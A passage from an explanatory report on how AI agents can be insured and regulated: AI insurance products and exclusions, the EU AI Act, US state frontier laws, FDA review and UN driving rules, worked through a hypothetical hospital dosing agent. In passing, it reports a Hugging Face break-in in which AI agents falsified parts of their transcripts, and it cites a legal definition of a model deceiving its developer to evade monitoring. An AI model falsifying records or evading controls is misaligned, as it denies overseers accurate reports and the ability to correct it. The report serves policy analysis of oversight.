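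*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the hardest cases, it considers only dependence on a few models new to insurance theory, and it found no public product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers. Cyber insurers also face losses at many companies at once, as when one faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Widely shared AI models may increase the problem. CSIS argues that it is worse for AI than in cyber insurance because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, although the CrowdStrike update did affect many companies at once.

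Insurers can exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for risks that insurers can't currently bear. This leaves the hospital exposed. It may recover little from the model's developer either, since OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The exclusion also creates a dispute over causes. If the agent used an outdated kidney result, the insurer might blame the model, and the hospital might blame the renamed laboratory test. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers can't enforce the exclusion without good logs.

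Governments have taken on losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism above what private insurers would accept. CSIS argues that a government backstop for AI would need a different design, because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

### Whether generative AI is insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, two concern premiums and coverage limits, and two concern law and public policy. The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI and singled out three problems in its summary: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and customers knowing more about the risk than insurers do. CSIS lists the same three in one passage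 but lists loss frequency instead of average loss in another. The Association expects losses to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they occur.

The Association describes its assessment as subjective, and it treats generative AI as a single category. Leung and colleagues judge each threat separately, using a shorter list of criteria. They rate hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as insurable. Dependence on one model fails three of their six criteria: losses aren't independent, the maximum loss isn't bounded, and no workable premium exists. The two assessments are compatible, because an insurer can accept a risk with no natural maximum if it caps what it will pay. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

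The hospital can limit its maximum loss by detecting errors quickly. A renamed kidney test would cause about one serious error a day. These errors would cost about $800,000 if staff stopped the agent after two days, but about $12 million if nobody noticed for 30. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask who can stop the agent and how often they practise doing so.

### Silent coverage and exclusions

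If the hospital's malpractice policy predates the agent, it may not mention AI. If the woman whose hearing was damaged made a claim, the insurer might pay because the policy covers dosing errors, or refuse because it never agreed to insure an autonomous agent. With this "silent coverage", the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the hospital can't be sure it is covered until it makes a claim.

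Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, where policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude the risk. The figure can only be rough, since insurers rarely ask about agents, and a company that sells explicit cover has a reason to emphasise the figure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) also describes silent coverage in professional, public liability, cyber and directors' insurance.

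Many insurers are excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective 1 January 2026. In July it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

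An insurer that has approval to use an exclusion may choose not to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. But exclusions can be very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the hospital's policy contained that phrase, a patient's lawyer who wrongly alleged that software had chosen a dose could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim about a doctor's mistake.

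The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow AI cover through revised definitions, application questions or restrictive exceptions instead of one obvious exclusion. CSIS reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, security officers were advised to check how their policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, a policy might not pay for what an AI agent does on its own.

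Published counts of what insurers cover seem to contradict one another. CSIS describes a table, adapted from work by Aon, that marks 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and ordinary business policy as excluded. Leung and colleagues found a public position for 461 combinations of threat and product, and classed 53% as covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. But they included 14 specialist AI products and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They call their figure for coverage an upper bound. Neither count weights the combinations by the money at risk, so neither can confirm or refute the estimate that 90% of exposure is silent. The hospital can probably buy AI cover, but it shouldn't assume that its present policies include any.

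### What three products ask for

**Munich Re's aiSure**, on sale since 2018, insures an AI system's performance. The insurer and the insured company agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. Leung and colleagues describe the policy as backing a guarantee that the insured company gives its own customers, so the hospital's supplier would buy the policy and the hospital would hold the guarantee.

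A guarantee like this needs an error common enough to measure. Serious dosing errors are too rare, but the supplier could promise at most 20 minor errors per 10,000 orders, and pharmacists could check 10,000 orders each quarter. If the true rate were 15 per 10,000, the count would still exceed 20 by chance in about 8% of quarters. If the rate doubled to 30, the count would exceed 20 in about 96% of quarters. The payment would be for missing the target, so a patient harmed by a serious error in a quarter that met it might have no claim under the guarantee.

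**Armilla** launched its liability policy in April 2025 with backing from insurers in the Lloyd's market. The policy covers underperformance, hallucinations, other inaccuracies and regulatory violations, up to a limit of $25 million. Armilla also sells a product warranty that suppliers can use to reassure buyers. CSIS and Leung and colleagues are specific about what Armilla covers but not about what its assessment requires a customer to prove. The hospital should ask for the assessment report, because Armilla may cover a risk that nobody has tested for.

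AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover linked to its standard, AIUC-1. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of them, including logging the agent's actions to help investigate incidents.

According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, certification starts with AIUC helping the supplier correct gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe use of tools, and an auditor reviews the evidence against the standard. The certification body BSI, which also offers the audit, says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once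 a year.

A buyer can ask for evidence that those required steps were taken. Other statements are advertising. The audit firm Sensiba, which earns fees from AIUC-1 audits, calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder, say that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. Passing is less conclusive than that suggests. If an agent resists all of 3,000 independent attacks, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks is 0.1%, but the test hardly measures ordinary dosing errors. Even if the 3,000 attempts had been ordinary orders, the bound would allow 500 serious errors a year at the hospital, costing $200 million.

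The table compares how these descriptions of the products use the four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Munich Re aiSure | Armilla | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | Essential: the policy depends on an agreed target | Implied, since "underperformance" needs a standard | A list of controls, with the supplier choosing which agent they apply to |
| **Simulation** | Performance tests against the target | An assessment whose contents aren't described | Tests for hallucinations and other failures, but no failure rate for the customer's own work |
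| **Red team** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Central: thousands of adversarial scenarios, repeated quarterly |
| **Postmortem** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Past incidents inform the scenarios, and logs must support investigations |

None of these descriptions mentions a safety case or a proof like the one for the hospital's dose-limit program. The hospital could offer an underwriter both but might get no discount.

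Some other products are a poor fit for the hospital. AXA XL's generative AI extension to its cyber policy is mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models, and the Geneva Association notes that the extension may not apply to users of someone else's service. Insurers can more easily assess a company that controls its model. The hospital bought its agent, so it can't show an underwriter much unless its contract gives it access to the supplier's records.

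### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and each supplier chooses which one to hire.

The founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so a lenient certificate would cost the company money. This is an advantage over an ordinary auditor, who collects the same fee whether or not the system later fails, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Leung and colleagues class the company as a managing general agent, a firm that selects and prices risks for insurers, who normally bear most of the losses.

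Suppose AIUC could earn $100,000 by approving an agent it should reject, and the approval adds a 2% chance of a $10 million claim. The expected loss is $200,000. If AIUC bore all of it, approving the agent would lose it $100,000 on average. If it bore a tenth, approval would cost it $20,000 on average and leave an expected profit of $80,000. AIUC also has a longer-term reason to be strict, because the insurers behind it might withdraw after too many claims. A hospital could ask AIUC what share of losses it keeps and whether it insures the agent it has certified. If AIUC doesn't insure that agent, the founders' reply doesn't apply to the certificate.

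Another problem is that AIUC helps correct gaps, so its later tests partly evaluate its own advice. California's new law will forbid auditors from evaluating their own advice in the audits it covers. A separate company could run the tests, but without insurance losses at stake, it would have less reason to be careful.

The certificate's scope may matter even more. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. He advises buyers to find out which model versions were audited and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. If the supplier released version 3.2 of the hospital's agent the week after a retest, the hospital could hold a valid certificate for almost three months before anyone tested the version its wards were using.

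### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Trout (2026) is optimistic about insurers in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that they profit when customers have fewer accidents and that lower risks let them cut premiums and attract more business. They can also justify safety research that no single customer would fund, because they benefit from accidents prevented across their whole market. AI developers, by contrast, are racing one another and may go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe.

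Anaesthesia is one of the best precedents. In the United States, malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society pooled confidential claims and used them to develop better practices. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment may explain part of the fall, but the project shows how a whole profession can use claims as postmortem evidence.

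Trout also answers the objection that insurers lack data on AI. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000. AI is easier to study than a reactor in one respect, because testers can cheaply try to make a live system fail.

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University doubt that insurers will behave this way, based on how cyber insurance has worked. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security, and their requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, insurers may even have financed the criminals behind the attacks they covered.

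Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and the industry now broadly requires controls such as two-step login. He adds that even crude premiums rise with a customer's activity, which discourages excessive risk. But a premium based only on activity would encourage the hospital to place fewer orders through the agent, not to make each order safer.

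The hospital's financial incentive to run more tests depends on whether the results can lower its premium. Going from 30,000 failure-free tests to 300,000 lowers the pessimistic bound by $18 million a year. If the premium fell by a tenth of that, the hospital would save $1.8 million a year. Having two pharmacists check the extra 270,000 orders would take 18,000 hours, or $1.44 million at $80 an hour, so the tests would pay for themselves within a year. If the insurer set premiums by the number of beds, the extra tests would save the hospital nothing on its premium.

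Schwarcz and Wolff seem to describe today's market more accurately. In anaesthesia, insurers had pooled claims data and agreed-upon practices they could reward. AI insurers have little shared data, and Trout and colleagues concede that competition encourages each company to keep its data to itself. Trout agrees with the sceptics that insurers will need help from public policy, including clearer liability and more sharing of incident data. CSIS treats the cyber insurance market as a warning because that market became profitable without developing good ways to verify what customers did.

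Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This can reduce what the insurer pays but leave the cause unfixed. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The hospital's policy should give it the right to receive that report. Otherwise, the insurer could pay for the woman's hearing loss while its lawyers kept the hospital from learning that a renamed laboratory test had caused it.

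## What regulators require

A hospital can switch insurers if one demands more tests than the supplier wants to run, but it can't switch regulators, who can keep the agent off the market. Some laws, including the European Union's rules for high-risk AI and the older rules for medical devices, cover a system's use on the ward. Others cover the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them.

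### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act also treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, for which the EU laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment. Many medical devices meet this condition.

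Most duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name. For the hospital's agent this is the supplier, which has to:

- identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life;
- test the system before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose;
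- make the system accurate and robust enough for that purpose, and able to resist manipulation;
- keep technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports, for ten years;
- build in automatic logs and ways for people to oversee the system.

The thresholds are a form of specification, and the provider could hardly show that its system resists manipulation without some red teaming. The Act doesn't require a mathematical proof or a safety case, and it lets the provider choose between simulated and real-world tests.

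It doesn't set the thresholds either. The supplier could promise at most 10 serious errors per 100,000 orders and pass 30,000 simulated orders without one. Its documents would then be in order, even though the agent might make 50 serious errors a year. Someone outside the company could object that this threshold doesn't suit a hospital, but only if they look at it.

#### Who assesses the system

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. For almost all the uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, providers do this themselves. They check their own documents and quality management, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, outside assessors currently have a role in Annex III only for biometric systems,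 such as face recognition.

For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessor examines the AI requirements at the same time. The assessor is usually a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has designated. A manufacturer can proceed without a notified body only if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

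Notified bodies also have to be competent in the technology. The Omnibus introduces a list of codes for the kinds of AI that each body may assess, including one for medical devices, one for generative AI, and one for emerging technologies such as "Agentic AI". Bodies that already assess products have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, they may examine AI systems if the authorities have checked certain competences.

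#### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act's requirements are general, so the EU relies on harmonised standards to turn them into technical ones. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the work ran late. In the Omnibus, the EU cited this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

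Suppliers may have to wait to learn exactly what they have to do. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws already protect people well enough to limit the duties under the AI Act. Its guidance on combining the two sets of rules is due on 1 August 2027, and its guidance on monitoring products after sale is due in September 2027. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission also published draft guidelines in July 2026 on which systems count as high-risk.

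Many existing systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a type and model before the starting date can keep selling that design without further certification until it makes a significant change. A supplier that updates its agent every three months would probably lose the exemption soon, though it might dispute whether a new language model is a significant change. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to put off improvements that would end it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

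#### After a serious incident

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) repeats the four outcomes that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Freshfields, a law firm, says an incident is reportable even if the system led to the harm indirectly. The supplier may therefore still have to report an incident in which a doctor caused harm by following the agent's bad advice.

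The European Commission's *Article 73* (2026), the official text as amended, gives a provider 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten if someone has died, and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider has to report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm before the deadline. The period can start when the deployer, here the hospital, becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital's staff wait a week before telling the provider, it may have only eight of its 15 days left.

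After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule protects the kind of replay the hospital's investigators used. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Article 73's duty to report took effect in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so the duty has little practical effect before December 2027. For medical devices, it will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

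### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of such models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrections "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

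Article 55 explicitly requires red teaming for these models but doesn't specify how many attempts a team must make or what result would be unacceptable. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must also send the AI Office a report before release explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. This report is close to a safety case. Their evaluations can include red teaming and simulations. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

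The Code also requires signatories to file a first incident report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model's parameters, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Later reports must analyse the root cause. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines on incidents cover only high-risk systems and don't address the duty of model developers.

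The European Union states in the Omnibus that signing a code of practice gives a developer no presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so millions of people may be using it before the Commission runs its own tests.

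### State laws in the United States

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The laws regulate frontier models, which Illinois defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They choose their own tests and thresholds.

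California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is at imminent risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires an outside audit, nor do California's newer laws on auditors.

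#### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a duty "with no analog in California or New York law."

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report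 within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules remove two of the weaknesses that made audits uninformative in the earlier example. The auditor can see internal documents, and the developer can't suppress an unfavourable report entirely. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

The Illinois Act requires a compliance audit, in which the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead says the audit covers model risks and mitigations. One of the Act's requirements is that developers follow their own frameworks. If a framework calls for a two-day red-team exercise before release, the auditor can confirm that the exercise took place, but the Act doesn't require the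 auditor to judge whether two days were enough.

#### What counts as a critical incident

Developers in Illinois have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it occurred, and 24 hours if it puts someone's life at imminent risk. The definition is narrow, however. It covers:

- access to or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
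- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in mention no injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception was serious enough. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but it is debatable whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The warnings in May and June would have been even less likely to require a report, although acting on them could have prevented the break-in.

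Under the Illinois reporting rules, a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short description. Unlike the EU's Article 73, the rules don't require an investigation or a correction. The developer has to describe in its framework how it responds to incidents, so it largely decides for itself what to do after one. From 2029, the state will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, which could help other developers if the reports contain enough detail.

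Illinois also requires developers to summarize the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The requirement could cover a system like the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

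### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026) describes the federal approach as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

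At the signing of SB 315, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reports. If they do, developers may be able to follow the federal rules instead of the state's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can recognise federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. The federal rules would have to include independent audits, and a voluntary promise to work with auditors probably wouldn't be enough.

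### Medical devices

None of the frontier laws asks whether the hospital's agent gets doses right. Medical-device law does, provided that the agent is a medical device.

In the EU, the agent is almost certainly a medical device. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that used a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device for that function, even though it didn't act on the human body. The court applied an older directive, but the current regulation also covers software with a medical purpose. It puts software in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, so the agent would probably fall in one of the two highest classes and need assessment by a notified body.

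Under the Omnibus, the high-risk rules don't cover AI that only assists users or saves time, unless its failure would endanger health. The supplier therefore couldn't avoid those rules by calling the agent a convenience feature of the ordering software.

In the United States, federal law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the doctor doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The hospital's agent would not qualify because it places orders itself. An agent that only proposed doses and explained its reasons might qualify. Tired doctors could still approve its proposals without reading them, so this boundary depends partly on how carefully doctors are likely to review them.

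#### The FDA's review

The supplier would need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the agent. If the agent were a new kind of device with moderate risk, the supplier would use the De Novo procedure. If the FDA judged the risk too high for that, the supplier would need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

In either case, the supplier submits a description of the intended use, a risk analysis, the software's requirements, and test results showing that the software meets them and works for the intended patients. For devices that connect to a network, the FDA also expects a threat model and penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break in. These tests overlap with the hospital's red-team exercise, but they might not include a forged referral letter that misleads the language model.

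The supplier chooses the limit on errors, such as one serious error per 100,000 orders, since the FDA has no general limit. FDA reviewers can reject the supplier's limit or ask for more evidence before any patient is at risk. When a company assesses its own product, no outside reviewer can do either.

#### Planned changes

Devices that change often would need frequent new reviews, so US law allows a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, gives the method for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method.

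The supplier's plan might cover additions to the drug list and adjustments to the agent's instructions. It could require every new version to complete 300,000 simulated orders without a serious error before it is used on a ward. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted error rate would pass this test only about 74% of the time. With four updates a year, the chance of passing all four tests would be about 30%. The plan therefore has to specify what happens after a failure, and the simplest option is for the hospital to keep the old version.

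A switch to another company's language model would be hard to include, because the supplier can't describe in advance how an unknown model will behave. The EU has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider planned and that were part of the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

### Automated driving

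United Nations vehicle rules combine the kinds of evidence more systematically. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Countries that apply it require manufacturers to get approval from a national authority before sale. The United States doesn't take part in this approval scheme and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

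UN experts later developed a broader method for assessing automated driving, with several parts that support one another:

- **Audit.** An assessor examines the manufacturer's safety management and its analysis of hazards.
- **Simulation.** The manufacturer runs the system through many more situations than it could stage physically, and shows that the simulator is credible.
- **Track tests.** Testers stage selected situations with a real vehicle, such as a car cutting in.
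- **Road tests.** The vehicle drives in ordinary traffic, which may include situations that nobody planned.
- **Monitoring.** After sale, the manufacturer collects data on how the system performs and reports important incidents.

New UN rules on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, build on this method and require a safety case.

The track tests help check the simulator as well as the car. If a vehicle brakes in 30 metres in the simulation and 38 on the track, the assessor has reason to doubt the simulated results for situations that nobody can stage safely. The hospital compared its simulation with shadow mode for the same reason. Medical regulators could ask for a similar combination: an audit of the supplier, a simulated ward, staged cases with actors, a supervised trial and reports on the system in use.

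The method has no part specifically about people who try to make the system fail. Separate UN rules cover vehicle cybersecurity, but an activist can make a vehicle fail without hacking it, for example by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

### What the hospital and its supplier would file

Before selling the agent in the EU, the supplier would send a notified body its technical documentation, risk analysis, test results and description of its quality management. From August 2028, this file would also have to cover the AI Act's requirements. The supplier would need help from the developer of the underlying language model. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs, and authorities will be able to fine companies that don't.

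The hospital wouldn't submit its own file before using the agent. Once the AI Act's duties apply, it would have to follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the agent, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Staff may discover some harm after that, so the hospital should keep the logs longer.

In the United States, the supplier would file with the FDA. Neither the supplier nor the hospital would have duties under the three state laws unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

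The antibiotic overdose that damaged a patient's hearing shows how incident-reporting rules differ. Under EU device law, the supplier would have to report it within 15 days, or within ten if such serious harm was unanticipated, and then investigate. In the United States, the hospital would have ten working days to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. The manufacturer would have to investigate the cause, and would have 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it had to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to public health.

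The three state laws would probably not require a report, because an overdose caused by an outdated kidney result is neither a catastrophe nor an obvious loss of control.

All these deadlines start only when someone realises that the agent may have contributed to the harm. If the hospital notices half of its serious errors, the regulator can hear about at most half of them. The pharmacists' rechecks would therefore give both the hospital and the regulator better information.

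### Safety or only paperwork

Seth and Sankarapu doubt that behavioural tests can rule out hidden objectives. They also think a company can satisfy the letter of a law by describing its own procedures, even if no outsider could check the claim behind them. Their example is the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act sets no standard for how accurate an explanation has to be, so a coloured map of the words that seemed to influence the model might be enough.

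Seth and Sankarapu's main example is California. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside safety checks and a way to shut models down. SB 53 also addresses catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu say the state kept the claims but dropped the means of verifying them. They are too harsh about SB 53's penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, but they are right that no outsider has to confirm a developer's risk assessment.

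They also expect the weakness to spread, because once one law accepts easily produced evidence, the next is likely to copy it. They consider this expectation reasonable but don't claim to have proven the cause. Illinois fits it only partly. Its legislators copied California's definitions but added the audit, so Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from transparency to verification.

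The best argument for these laws is that bad procedures cause accidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI saw an alert and let the test continue. A better benchmark would not have changed that decision, but a clear rule about who must stop a test might have. An auditor can check whether a company has such a rule and follows it. Illinois penalises developers that break their own frameworks or make materially misleading statements about them, so prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its written commitments. Legislators would struggle to set a lasting technical pass mark, since a test that is difficult when they draft a law may be easy by the time it takes effect.

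This argument justifies checking procedures, but a dangerous system with good records could still pass. The supplier that chose a limit of 10 serious errors per 100,000 orders would pass an audit of whether it followed its own plan. A regulator checks safety more directly when it can reject that limit before sale, as the FDA and the notified bodies can. The frontier laws mostly require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves. Auditors would check safety more directly if they also had to judge whether those promises were adequate, but nobody yet agrees on what would be adequate for frontier models.

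The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Evidence required | Who checks | When | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU high-risk AI** | Specification with thresholds; tests; resistance to manipulation | The provider for most Annex III uses; usually a notified body for products | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days; investigate and correct |
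| **EU models with systemic risk** | Model evaluations and red teaming; simulation optional under the Code | The AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Report "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days and a root-cause analysis under the Code |
| **California SB 53** | The developer's own framework and risk assessments; no set test | State officials, mainly afterwards | Since January 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
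| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same as California | State officials, mainly afterwards | From January 2027 | Report within 72 hours |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Much the same as California, plus an audit of compliance | An auditor the developer chooses; state officials | Framework and yearly audits from January 2028 | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk; no separate duty to investigate |
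| **White House accord** | Internal controls and an outside audit | An auditor, with no legal enforcement | Since September 2026 | No enforceable duty |
| **EU medical devices** | Specification, risk analysis, tests and clinical evidence | A notified body for higher-risk devices | Before sale and during use, already in force | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days; investigate and correct |
| **FDA medical devices** | Specification, risk analysis, performance tests and security tests | The FDA | Before sale, and before significant changes outside an authorised plan | Manufacturer reports within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent, and investigates; hospital reports within 10 working days |
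| **UN automated driving** | Safety management, simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring | The national approval authority | Before sale and during use | Report critical incidents and correct safety problems |
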